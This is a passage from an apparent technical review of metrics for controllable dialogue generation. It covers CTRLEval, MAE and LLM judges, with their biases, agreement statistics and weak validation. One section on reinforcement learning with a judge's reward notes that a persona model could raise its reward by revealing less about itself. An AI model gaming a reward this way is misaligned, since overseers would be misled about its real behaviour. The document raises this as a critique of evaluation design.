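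Ke and colleagues also applied the discriminators to text unlike their training data. The sentiment discriminator was trained on film reviews and the topic discriminator on HuffPost news. Their accuracy was 94.15% and 91.54% on test data from the same sources, but the evaluated texts, such as continuations of "The painting", were neither reviews nor news. A classifier trained on DailyDialog and applied to DailyDialog contexts has an easier task, so CTRLEval's lead might not hold for dialogue.

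One example shows an advantage of CTRLEval over a confident classifier. Both texts were supposed to be positive. The first mostly summarises a book's plot and adds that the writer liked it, and people rated it 3.8. The second praises a book throughout and was rated 4.6. The classifier gave them nearly identical scores in the wrong order, 0.9982 and 0.9978, while CTRLEval scored them in the right order, 0.933 and 0.986. Ke and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, but classifiers often give nearly all clear cases a probability close to 1, which makes them poor at measuring how strongly a text expresses an attribute.

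### What makes CTRLEval work

Weighting the patterns improves the attribute score very little. On the topic texts, the Pearson correlation was 0.519 with the weights and 0.509 with a plain average of the patterns. Taking only the highest pattern score gave 0.517, and taking only the lowest gave 0.415.

The gap in the prompt matters more. When Ke and colleagues kept PEGASUS but replaced their patterns with input formats that have no gap to fill, the correlation fell to 0.438 with GPT perplexity's format and 0.397 with BARTScore's. Using many patterns also helps. When they drew 20 random sets of patterns at each of several sizes, larger sets gave a higher average correlation, and the results varied less between draws.

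The results improve slowly with model size. With T5, another pretrained model that can fill gaps, the Kendall correlation for sentiment rose from 0.177 with 60 million parameters to 0.208 with 770 million. PEGASUS reached 0.211 and BART 0.195.

In the first of two further checks on the topic texts, Ke and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each of the four systems. CTRLEval beat the discriminator and BLEURT on all four, and its results varied less from system to system. This is encouraging because a metric that works only on some systems' texts can't compare systems fairly.

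The other check tested CTRLEval on texts of different quality. Ke and colleagues sorted the texts by coherence rating and drew four overlapping samples, ranging from mostly poor texts to mostly good ones. CTRLEval's correlation was higher and steadier across the samples than the other metrics', but they reported this only for coherence. The result doesn't show whether the attribute score still works when all the texts are well written, which is the situation evaluators of current language models face.

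### How MAE works

MAE replaces the list of label words with a single answer, "yes", which can apply to any request. This removes CTRLEval's main obstacle to handling persona sentences.

The model is T5, which has an encoder that processes one text and a decoder that produces another. Zeng and colleagues freeze it, meaning that they leave all its parameters unchanged, and compute the score as follows:

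1. The encoder receives a series of trained vectors followed by the reply.
2. The decoder receives another series of trained vectors, the requested attribute values, and a template such as "The emotion controls the response", followed by a gap.
3. The score is the probability that the model puts "yes" in the gap.

For reply A and the request "happiness", the encoder would receive "Wow, congratulations! When was it?" and the decoder would receive "happiness" and the emotion template. For reply D, the decoder would receive "I like to skate" and the same template with "persona" in place of "emotion". Each attribute gets its own score, so reply A can score high for both happiness and a question.

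The trained vectors take the place of words in the input but don't have to match any real word. Training adjusts their numbers until the model gives the intended answers. Zeng and colleagues added them because the wording of a handwritten template can bias the score. In the untrained model, there is little reason for "yes" to follow "The emotion controls the response" more often when the reply shows the emotion, so training the vectors has to establish that connection.

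Zeng and colleagues describe MAE as needing no additional large-scale labelled data, but they don't say what data they trained the vectors on, how many examples they used, or which examples counted as "no". They write that MAE needs no reference answer "when tested", which suggests that training used human replies. The obvious sources would be DailyDialog and ConvAI2, with each reply paired with its own label as a "yes" example and with a different label as a "no" example.

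If so, MAE is a supervised metric and could have learned the annotators' habits, as a DailyDialog classifier does. Its training would also closely resemble that of DCG, Zeng and colleagues' own dialogue system, which is trained to give a human reply a higher probability with its true attributes than with altered ones. MAE might then score DCG's replies higher for reasons unrelated to how people read them.

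MAE also leaves out the context. If someone says "I love skating" and the reply is "Me too!", a reader learns that the second speaker likes skating, but nothing in MAE's input mentions skating. The metric is therefore better suited to replies that express an attribute on their own.

Another design choice affects how to interpret the score. MAE uses the probability of "yes" by itself, without comparing it with "no". Ke, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *DecompEval*, a later metric from the same lead author as CTRLEval, make that comparison:

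$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.3 for two replies, but "no" has 0.1 for one and 0.6 for the other. MAE would score both replies 0.3, while the formula would score them 0.75 and 0.33. The two methods would give nearly the same scores if training had moved almost all the probability onto "yes" and "no", but Zeng and colleagues don't report whether it did.

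### MAE's scores for whole systems

MAE and the trained classifiers ranked the nine systems that Zeng and colleagues tested on DailyDialog very similarly. The Spearman correlation between their scores is 0.95 for emotion and 0.92 for speech act. Someone who already has a good classifier would therefore learn little more from MAE about which system expresses labels better.

On ConvAI2, there is no classifier to compare MAE with, but three of the six systems never received the persona. MAE ranks those three lower, as a basic test of the metric requires.

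| System | Receives the persona | MAE, persona |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | no | 19.21 |
| DialoGPT, unmodified | no | 23.12 |
| Prompt tuning | no | 24.56 |
| PPLM | yes | 25.03 |
| CTRL | yes | 26.12 |
| DCG | yes | 30.42 |

The margin is narrow, with only half a point between prompt tuning and PPLM. The score isn't the percentage of replies that express the persona, since a system that has never seen the persona can get 23 or 24. Scores for different attributes aren't comparable, so DCG's 72.61 for emotion and 30.42 for persona don't mean that it is more than twice as good at emotions.

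### The human study

To test MAE against human judgement, Zeng and colleagues sampled 100 examples from their two datasets and collected replies from three systems. Two were their own, DCG and a version of DCG without the part of its training that separates attributes. The third was CTRL, which in this study means DialoGPT fine-tuned with the requested attributes in its input. Five people rated how well each reply showed the requested attributes:

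- 1 if the reply was completely inconsistent with the attribute;
- 2 if it had the same meaning as the attribute but no explicit attribute words;
- 3 if it contained clear attribute words.

Agreement among the raters was 0.63 on DailyDialog and 0.58 on ConvAI2. Zeng and colleagues don't name the coefficient, so these figures are not directly comparable with the alpha of 0.62 in the CTRLEval study. They also don't say whether the raters knew which system had written each reply, which matters because the metric's developers built two of the systems.

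All three systems build on the same small model, DialoGPT, and were trained on the same datasets, so the test shows how well MAE distinguishes between replies of one fairly narrow kind. It provides little evidence about how well MAE handles replies from a large language model that is given the request in its prompt, because those replies tend to be longer and more fluent.

The table compares the systems' average human ratings with their scores on the full test sets.

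| | CTRL | DCG | DCG without separation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, people (1–3) | 2.20 | 2.35 | 1.70 |
| Emotion, classifier accuracy | 67.34 | 70.66 | 60.41 |
| Emotion, MAE | 69.55 | 72.61 | 64.57 |
| Speech act, people (1–3) | 2.05 | 2.85 | 2.30 |
| Speech act, classifier accuracy | 33.50 | 38.98 | 38.07 |
| Speech act, MAE | 36.15 | 41.63 | 39.45 |
| Persona, people (1–3) | 1.70 | 2.17 | 1.61 |
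| Persona, MAE | 26.12 | 30.42 | 28.53 |

For emotion and speech act, both automatic scores rank the three systems as people do. For persona, MAE, P-SIM and P-NLI all rank the reduced version of DCG above CTRL, while people rank it slightly below. MAE still correlates well with the ratings of single replies, so this reversal is probably not the main reason P-SIM and P-NLI do so badly.

The speech-act results also contain a much larger disagreement between the classifier and the human raters, which is not visible in the rankings. DCG's average human rating is 2.85, so at most 7.5% of its ratings could be 1, even if all the others were 3. The raters therefore judged the requested act to be present at least 92.5% of the time, but the classifier detected it in only 39% of DCG's replies. The human ratings cover only a sample of the test set, but a random sample of this size is very unlikely to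 produce such a gap.

Either the classifier misses most of the speech acts that people recognise, or the raters were very lenient. Both are plausible, because the classifier assigns only one act to each reply and a lenient rater could count nearly any statement as informing. The emotion figures are compatible, because DCG's rating of 2.35 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 32.5% and the classifier finds 29%. Quoting the speech-act accuracies as the share of successful replies calls for much more caution.

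### The correlations

Zeng and colleagues report three coefficients for each attribute, calculated over single replies. The classifier column uses the predicted label, which counts as right or wrong, so it is at a disadvantage against graded scores that can show degrees of success. The last column shows MAE without its trained vectors.

| | MAE | Classifier label | CTRLEval | MAE, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
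| Emotion, Pearson | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Emotion, Spearman | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Emotion, Kendall | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Speech act, Pearson | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| Speech act, Spearman | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.21 |
| Speech act, Kendall | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.27 | −0.18 |
| Persona, Pearson | 0.58 | – | 0.41 | −0.05 |
| Persona, Spearman | 0.58 | – | 0.36 | 0.26 |
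| Persona, Kendall | 0.44 | – | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Zeng and colleagues are mostly right that MAE beats the classifiers and the persona metrics by a large margin and has higher correlations than CTRLEval. However, CTRLEval has a slightly higher Pearson correlation for emotion, and the classifier has a slightly higher Kendall correlation for speech acts. Both differences are about 0.01, too small to matter with at most 300 replies per dataset. MAE and CTRLEval therefore seem about equally good on emotion, and MAE's advantage over the classifier on speech acts is uncertain.

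CTRLEval's result for emotion is impressive for a metric that required no training. Its result for speech acts is poor, possibly because of the label words. There are many natural ways to fill a gap after a reply with "happiness", but "directive" and "commissive" are technical terms that PEGASUS would rarely produce in ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues don't report which prompts and label words they used for CTRLEval on dialogue, and a better set might have raised the correlation.

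The same omission makes the persona comparison hard to interpret. CTRLEval divides the requested label's probability by the total for all labels, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain what replaced that total for persona sentences. Their version had a correlation of 0.41, while P-SIM and P-NLI were both close to zero.

### What the trained vectors contribute

Without the trained vectors, MAE is worse than CTRLEval on every coefficient in the table. Its correlation for speech acts is negative, so replies that people rated higher tended to get a lower probability of "yes". Prompting a pretrained model to complete a sentence with "yes" is therefore not enough. Most of MAE's agreement with people comes from training, so the missing information about the training data is a serious gap.

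It also makes the comparison with CTRLEval less informative. If MAE's vectors were trained on labelled replies from DailyDialog and ConvAI2, then only MAE was trained on material like the test data. A fairer comparison would give both metrics the same labelled examples, perhaps by using them to choose CTRLEval's patterns.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the template matters. Template 1 is "The response is related to the emotion", and template 2 is "The response is about the emotion", with corresponding changes for speech act and persona. The table shows Spearman correlations with and without the trained vectors.

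| | Original template | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, trained | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Emotion, untrained | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Speech act, trained | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Speech act, untrained | −0.21 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Persona, trained | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Persona, untrained | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

In Zeng and colleagues' results with trained vectors, only one of the nine correlation coefficients, the Pearson correlation for emotion, differs by less than 0.005 between templates 1 and 2. The Spearman correlations for emotion and speech act each differ by about 0.06. These results contradict their statement that the two templates' correlations are within 0.50% of each other.

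The broader claim is still correct. Changing the template moves the correlation with human judgement for emotion by as much as 0.51 when the vectors are untrained, and by at most 0.06 when they are trained. The template's wording matters much less after training, but differences of a few hundredths between MAE and another metric could still come from the choice of template alone.

The choice of pretrained model makes little difference. With BART, the Pearson correlations are 0.68 for emotion, 0.55 for speech act and 0.56 for persona, almost the same as with T5.

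### Explicit words and the rating scale

A high correlation with these ratings doesn't necessarily mean that MAE is good at recognising when an attribute is present. The scale gives one extra point for the right meaning and another for explicit attribute words. For "I like to skate", a reply that says "I like skating" gets a 3, but Reply D, "I was out on the ice all morning", can get at most a 2, however obvious the connection is to a reader.

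For a persona, the scale also doesn't record how many of the requested facts a reply expresses. In the example with five persona sentences, CTRL's reply, "Just like to skate and ski", covers one of them. DCG's reply, about liking to write poetry and skate, covers two. Both contain clear attribute words, so both could get a 3.

The emphasis on explicit words can affect which metric correlates better with the ratings, as an invented example shows. Suppose 30% of replies are rated 1, 30% are rated 2 and 40% are rated 3. One metric detects presence perfectly, giving 1 to every reply rated 2 or 3 and 0 to the rest. Another detects only explicit words, giving 1 to replies rated 3 and 0 to all others. The Pearson correlation with the ratings is 0.87 for the first metric and 0.88 for the second, even though the second misses every reply that expresses the attribute indirectly.

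MAE's correlations could therefore partly reflect detection of words such as "great" and "wow". Zeng and colleagues could check this by calculating how well MAE separates ratings of 1 from ratings of 2, leaving out all the replies with explicit words, but they don't report this comparison. For speech acts, it isn't clear what an explicit word would be, since people usually ask a question without using the word "question".

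A better study would collect two ratings for each reply, one for whether the attribute is present and one for how explicitly the reply states it. Raters would then score reply D high on presence and low on explicitness, and researchers could calculate a metric's correlation with each rating separately.

### Later use and retesting

Researchers have not widely replaced classifiers with either metric. *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) includes CTRLEval among the field's metrics, but later experiments on controlled generation mostly still used trained classifiers. For example, *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) measures control of sentiment and topic with fine-tuned DeBERTa models.

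The clearest case is *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024), which builds directly on the work behind MAE, by Zeng and colleagues, and includes DCG among the systems tested. Zhong, Li and colleagues nevertheless measure control by the average accuracy of predicted labels. Their data consist of reviews with category labels such as sentiment and tense, so they did not need a metric that could also handle sentences. Shin and colleagues, who worked on DailyDialog itself, likewise used trained classifiers and human ratings.

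MAE is most useful for persona sentences, because no classifier can cover them. Some persona studies from 2025 still relied on entailment models. None of this later work retests MAE's agreement with human judgement, so the evidence for that agreement comes from one study by MAE's developers.

CTRLEval has had one informative retest, though it did not cover attributes. For DecompEval, CTRLEval's lead author and a partly new team compared several metrics with human ratings of 1,600 news summaries. The table gives Spearman correlations for metrics not trained on such ratings.

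| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRLEval | 0.217 | 0.301 | 0.132 | 0.196 |
| BARTScore | 0.322 | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.264 |
| DecompEval | 0.341 | 0.455 | 0.285 | 0.355 |

BARTScore beats CTRLEval on all four qualities here. In the original CTRLEval study, CTRLEval did better on coherence, with a Spearman correlation of 0.42 against 0.38 for BARTScore on the sentiment texts. Even an untrained metric's agreement with people can therefore vary considerably between kinds of text.

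DecompEval's own method is closer to MAE's, but it uses FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained on about 1,800 tasks to follow written instructions. An evaluator can therefore ask an ordinary question, such as whether a response is coherent given the dialogue history, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" without training any vectors. The evaluator first asks the question about each sentence separately, then adds the answers to the input and asks about the whole text. Ke, Huang and colleagues tested this on general qualities such as coherence, but an evaluator could use the same format to ask whether a reply is happy or shows that the speaker likes to skate.

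## Large language models as judges of an attribute

A judge model is a large language model that an evaluator instructs to score or compare replies. MAE's "yes" probability was a forerunner, but a judge model can work without labelled examples or trained vectors. The evaluator defines the attribute in ordinary words, so the same model can check an emotion, a speech act, a style or a persona sentence.

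### Five kinds of question

In the running example, the request is for a happy reply that includes a question. An evaluator could ask a judge model about reply B, "Congratulations, that is wonderful news", in at least five ways. The answers here are invented.

| Form | Question | Answer for reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does the reply express happiness and ask a question? | no |
| Rubric score | How well does it meet the request, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully)? | 3 |
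| Probability-weighted score | The same question, averaged over the possible scores | 3.2 |
| Checklist | Is it happy? Does it ask a question? | yes; no |
| Comparison | Does reply A or reply B meet the request better? | A |

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) uses three of these forms. Seven language models play fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds, and Selene Mini, a small open model built for evaluation, judges their replies. The judge answers a yes-or-no question about whether a reply openly refuses the user's request. It also gives scores from 1 to 5 for how well the reply fits the character's background and style, and for whether it stays in character. In the comparisons, the judge chooses between the model's answer and a reference answer from the dataset, so that part of the evaluation isn't reference-free,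 though comparing two systems' replies would need no reference.

When a judge gives whole-number scores, many replies get the same score. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, use the judge's probabilities to get finer scores. They control a model's style by changing its internal activations, then have GPT-4.1-mini rate a trait such as humour from 0 to 100. From the judge's twenty most likely outputs, they keep the whole numbers in that range and average them, weighted by probability. Suppose a judge gives the scores 70, 80 and 90 probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for one reply, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for another. The most likely score is 80 for both, but the weighted averages are 83 and 81. The method requires access to the judge's probabilities.

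The checklist solves a different problem, which is that a developer can't tell from a score of 3 what went wrong in reply B. Another reply could get the same score for the opposite reason.

| Reply | Single score | Happy? | Question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Wow, congratulations! When was it?" | 5 | yes | yes |
| B: "Congratulations, that is wonderful news." | 3 | yes | no |
| "When was it?" | 3 | no | yes |

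If most of a system's replies get a 3, the checklist shows whether they lack happiness or lack questions. Averaging the two answers would hide this difference again, because reply B and "When was it?" would both get 0.5.

### One score or three small questions

*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a single score with a set of smaller questions. Its method, PRISM, covers three aspects of a reply, namely its purpose, how it treats the other person, and how it is worded. For each aspect, the judge model chooses between three labels written for the persona. For a very agreeable persona, the labels for how the reply treats the other person are A (warm and accommodating), B (too bland or mixed to tell) and C (blunt). The score for each aspect is the probability of label A divided by the total probability of the three labels, the same kind of calculation as in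 CTRLEval. The final score is the unweighted average of the three aspect scores.

Only label A counts towards the score. A bland reply with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 therefore scores the same as a blunt one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although only the second contradicts the persona. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look at all three probabilities.

Li and colleagues tested the method on dialogues where they knew which reply fitted which persona. In the easy set, each mismatch pairs a reply with the opposite persona, such as a warm reply with a disagreeable speaker. The mismatches in the hard set are subtler. In one example, a friend congratulates an agreeable speaker on finishing a book. The correct reply thanks the friend for their kindness, while the mismatched reply, written for an extrovert, also thanks them but proposes dinner and drinks that night.

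The table gives two measures, as percentages. "Pairs" is how often the right combination scores higher than a wrong one, with a tie counting as half. "Outright" is how often it scores higher than all the wrong ones, with a tie counting as a failure. For the last row, three graduate students rated 50 groups from each set.

| | Easy, pairs | Easy, outright | Hard, pairs | Hard, outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
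| Llama 3.1, single score | 70.9 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 93.3 | 93.3 | 75.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5, single score | 85.9 | 77.8 | 71.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 97.6 | 97.6 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5.4, single score | 98.5 | 97.0 | 78.9 | 44.6 |
| People | 99.6 | 98.0 | 90.5 | 75.0 |

Li and colleagues point out that PRISM with Qwen2.5 beats the much stronger GPT-5.4 on outright wins in the hard set. Much of that lead comes from ties. Each easy group has only one rival, so the share of ties is twice the difference between the first two columns, which gives 31% for Llama's single scores, 16% for Qwen's and none for PRISM. Ties must also be the main reason Llama wins outright only 3.9% of the time on the hard set, because random guessing without ties would win a third of the time. On the pairs measure, PRISM with Qwen leads GPT-5.4 by only two points on the hard set and trails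 it by one on the easy set.

PRISM makes the smaller judges better, even on pairs. But it changes two things at once, replacing one question with three and whole numbers with probabilities. The probabilities may matter more. Qwen gets 79% of the hard pairs right with only the question about how the reply treats the other person, and 81% with all three questions. On the easy set, Llama does better with the question about wording alone (95%) than with the average of the three (93%). The comparison doesn't include a probability-weighted version of the single score, which would have separated the two effects.

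People were about ten points better than any LLM judge on the hard pairs. LLM judges tend to give high scores to replies that are fluent and suit the conversation but belong to a slightly different character.

### Four biases

Evaluators have to guard against several biases in judge models:

- order bias, a preference for a reply because of its position in the prompt;
- length bias, a preference for a reply because it is longer or shorter;
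- self-preference, higher scores for text that the judge model itself wrote;
- reluctance to call ties, choosing a winner where people see no difference.

Recent dialogue studies mostly guard against order and length bias without measuring either. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), one language model played a customer with a particular personality while another booked a hotel or restaurant. The booking model received a description of the personality, an instruction to adapt to whatever the conversation revealed, or neither. Two judge models, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, then compared pairs of dialogues and chose the one the customer would probably find more satisfying. The order within each pair was random, as in the comparisons by Luz de Araujo and colleagues.

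Randomising the order of responses stops position bias from favouring one system, but it still makes the better system's lead look smaller than it is. Suppose system X is better than system Y in 70% of pairs, and the judge decides on content in 80% of pairs but picks whichever response comes first in the other 20%. X would win 76% of comparisons if it always came first, 56% if it always came second, and 66% in random order. Evaluators can measure the bias by showing the judge every pair in both orders and counting how often its choice changes. Neither study reports such a count.

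Luz de Araujo and colleagues tell the judge that a longer response isn't necessarily better, while Shoaeinaeini and colleagues tell it not to favour shorter dialogues. Neither study tests whether its instruction works.

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) provides some evidence on self-preference. It used GPT-4o to rate the style of advice from several models, including GPT-4o itself, and then repeated part of the analysis with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. For the text that GPT-4o had written, the two judges agreed on 12 of 13 effects. This is reassuring about the study's conclusions, but each effect is a difference between two ways of prompting the same model. If GPT-4o gave all its own text an extra half point, the half point would cancel out here, but it would bias a comparison between different models' replies.

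The tendency to avoid ties is easier to see. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues had two paid annotators compare each of 175 pairs of dialogues, with "About the same" as an option. The annotators chose it in 22% of their ratings, while GPT-5-mini called a tie in 7.4% of pairs and Gemma 4 in 0.6%. Because Gemma almost never called a tie, it disagreed with nearly all of those ratings, so its agreement with people could not have been much above 78%. The table shows agreement with and without ties, averaged over the two judges.

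| | All ratings | Kappa | Without ties | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and person | 59.0% | 0.34 | 76.3% | 0.53 |
| Person and person | 47.4% | 0.19 | 65.1% | 0.30 |

### Can a judge replace an annotator?

The judges in that table agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. This can happen when people share a general opinion but make individual errors around it. Suppose two people each match the general opinion on 80% of pairs, and their errors are independent. They will agree with each other on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs. A judge that matches the general opinion on 95% of pairs, also with independent errors, will agree with each person on $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 77\%$.

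Pooling the human labels makes the comparison even more favourable to the judge. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found that a judge agreed with human labels for genre, style and tone slightly more than people agreed with each other. The study notes that it compared the judge's labels with the combined human verdict, in which individual quirks partly cancel out, but compared each person's labels with another individual's.

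Shoaeinaeini and colleagues conclude that their judges are reliable substitutes for human observers. That is fair for satisfaction when there is a clear winner, but people never checked the judges' personality scores. To score personality, each judge picked the three most evident of ten traits in the customer's behaviour and rated them from 1 to 5. The requested trait got 0 if it wasn't among the three. The average score was 4.9 for extraversion, 1.0 for introversion and 0.1 for being closed to new experiences.

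The customers with the last two traits did behave differently, using about seven words per turn while customers with the other traits averaged between 12 and 37. The judges apparently took this brevity for a language model's normal behaviour, since they also described a customer with no assigned personality as stable or conscientious. A judge given a one-sentence description of introversion may still fail to detect it. People might also miss it in a short hotel booking, but only human ratings of the traits could show whether they do.

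### Small checks and easy cases

In many studies, researchers check their judge on a small sample. Luz de Araujo and colleagues, for example, had one author rate 50 items in each of five settings.

| What the judge decides | Form | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply refuse? | yes or no | 98% | 0.96 |
| Which answer suits the character better? | comparison | 72% | 0.44 |
| Which answer to a general question is better? | comparison | 58% | 0.12 |
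| How well does the reply fit the persona? | 1 to 5 | 64% | – |
| How strong is a personality trait? | 1 to 5 | 62% | – |

The paper reports an overall kappa of 0.65 and calls it substantial agreement, but that average covers both nearly perfect results and nearly worthless ones, such as a kappa of 0.12. The paper attributes this low value to pairs in which both answers were equally good or bad. The prompt forced the judge to choose a winner in such cases, so a "tie" option might have raised the agreement.

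Their main finding, that models gradually lose their persona in long dialogues, depends heavily on the persona ratings, for which they give no kappa. The judge was within one point of the author on 94% of these ratings, but two people choosing scores at random on a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, and more often if most scores were at the same end. Li and colleagues also tested Selene Mini, which preferred the right combination in only 66% of their hard pairs. The main finding may well be right, because telling HAL 9000 from a standard chatbot is much easier than telling agreeable from extroverted, but one person's 50 ratings are weak evidence for it.

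Izawa and colleagues found that their judge could rate incoherent text as showing a trait. One "humorous" answer, which had broken down into repetitions of the word "like", scored 69 out of 100 for humour and 2 for coherence. To separate the trait from the quality of the text, they selected 60 pairs of answers that the judge had rated at least 80 for coherence. Three annotators chose the answer in each pair that showed more of the trait, and agreed with the judge 92.8% of the time.

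The matching rules out the possibility that people were simply choosing the better-written text. But in every pair, one answer had a trait score above 80 and the other scored between 10 and 30. Two versions of a system are more likely to have closer scores, such as 55 and 65, and this check doesn't show whether people would notice that difference. It also used only ten pairs for each of the six traits.

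A human check of a judge can be uninformative when nearly all the items have the same answer. In *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (2026), a study of simulated patients with substance use disorder, a judge matched descriptions of a patient's thinking to sentences in a dialogue. Five PhD students reviewed 51 of these matches, and the majority accepted 47. With so few items, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 19%. Reviewing only the judge's matches also can't show how many correct sentences it missed. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), Deng, Zhang and colleagues describe the human check of their scores for empathy and ethical guidance as small-scale.

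### A judge's answers as a training signal

Errors in a judge matter more when developers use its scores for training. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a patient, a student or a chat partner without drifting out of character. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether each line was consistent with the persona, and the trained model received a reward for consistent lines. Consistency, judged in the same way, rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student, relative to the untrained model.

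This is circular, like scoring a system with the classifier that steered it. As with metrics that only count contradictions, the model could also raise its reward by revealing less about itself. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may also penalise a justified change of mind. For example, a patient in counselling should presumably be able to feel better eventually.

The judge was tested more thoroughly than most. Thirty annotators rated excerpts from 1 to 6, and ratings of 4 or more counted as "consistent". According to the paper's tables, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time (kappa 0.55), while people agreed with each other 73% of the time (kappa 0.30). The main text gives lower figures, 77% (kappa 0.40) for the judge and 69% (kappa 0.06) for people.

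The tables also pair two figures that can't describe the same comparison. For one measure of consistency in casual chat, they list 49.6% agreement beside a kappa of 0.504, calculated as Fleiss' kappa, the version for several raters. With two possible answers, chance agreement under Fleiss' kappa is at least 50%, so a value of 0.504 requires at least 75% agreement. The judge is ahead of the human raters in both sets of averages, but it is unclear by how much.

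### The newest results on tone, style and emotion

Some of the best results are for changes of tone. For *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset of conversations whose tone shifts, Gemini 3 Flash labelled whether the tone changed and in which direction, using the same guidelines as the human annotators. Its kappa with the majority human label was 0.89 for the change and 0.93 for the direction. These values are very high for a stylistic attribute, although using majority labels raises the agreement here too.

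*S³-Bench* (2026) tests whether a voice assistant adapts its explanations to the listener's academic background. Four annotators and a judge model each inferred the background from the assistant's style in 400 dialogues, and the judge agreed with individual annotators 79% to 83% of the time. When they disagreed, they were usually only one level apart. The sample is much larger than in most of these checks, but the paper does not correct these agreement figures for chance.

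Results for emotional qualities are more mixed. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), an LLM judge received three examples of human ratings with each reply it scored. It agreed more closely with the average of five raters on emotion and harm than on how human the assistant seemed.

*Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) compared human and automatic rankings of six models as emotional companions. It measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.97 for the two judge models but 0.58 for the four human annotators. The judges' rankings did not closely match the average human ranking. The Spearman correlation between them was 0.55, and with six models it would have to reach about 0.89 to be distinguishable from chance.

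Agreement between judges can still help an evaluator decide which individual judgements to trust. In the hotel and restaurant study, the two judges chose the same answer for 74% of pairs. On those pairs, leaving out ties, they agreed with people 83% of the time, compared with 76% overall. An evaluator with a limited budget could send only the pairs on which the judges disagreed to human annotators.

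### When judges and people answer different questions

Human ratings support a model judge's scores only if people and the model rate the same attribute. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (Zhu, 2026), systems rewrote neutral Chinese sentences in the style of fictional characters. The judge, DeepSeek V3, rated from 1 to 5 how well each rewrite kept the intended meaning, suited the context and matched the character's way of speaking. Five people rated faithfulness to the meaning, naturalness and overall usability, also from 1 to 5.

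| System | Judge: persona | Judge: meaning | People: meaning | People: naturalness | People: usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 with a prompt | 4.92 | 4.46 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 2.81 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.80 | 4.20 | 4.47 | 2.60 | 2.73 |
| Zhu's system | 3.14 | 4.81 | 4.41 | 2.83 | 2.93 |

The language model judge gave Zhu's system the lowest persona score, but people rated it the most usable. Zhu attributes GLM-4.7's high persona score partly to the judge's bias, which gives higher scores to replies full of a character's trademark words. In one example, GLM-4.7 added references to alchemy and a contract with the character's homeland to a neutral sentence about having no weekend plans and continuing to train.

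That explanation is plausible, but the human ratings can't confirm it because nobody asked the raters how well the rewrites matched the characters. The closest question was about naturalness, which included avoiding forced catchphrases, and the raters put GLM-4.7 first on that too. Zhu suggests that familiar words also swayed them. Alternatively, GLM-4.7 may really sound more like the characters but change what they say in the process.

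The judge and the people both answered one question, whether the rewrite kept the original meaning, and their answers were very different. People rated ordinary fine-tuning highest, at 4.47, and GLM-4.7 far lower, at 3.24. The judge ranked ordinary fine-tuning last, although Zhu describes an example of its output as nearly word for word the same as the original. This disagreement is stronger evidence against the judge than the one over persona and usability.

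*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, has a similar mismatch. Its judge rates how well a reply suits the particular listener. *Ψ-Bench* validates this score by showing that it is higher for arguments that changed someone's mind and for counselling replies that experts rated highly. This suggests that personalised replies tend to be good, but a judge that gave high personalisation scores to any good reply would pass the same test.

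### Changing the judge model

A judge's measured agreement with people applies only to the model and prompt that were tested. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues had Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 5 how well a booking model adapted to the customer's personality. When the booking model had no information about the personality, Gemma 4 gave it an average of 1.4 and GPT-5-mini gave it 3.1, largely because GPT-5-mini gave higher scores for a calm, organised manner. The two judges' scores across models, traits and conditions had a Spearman correlation of only 0.15.

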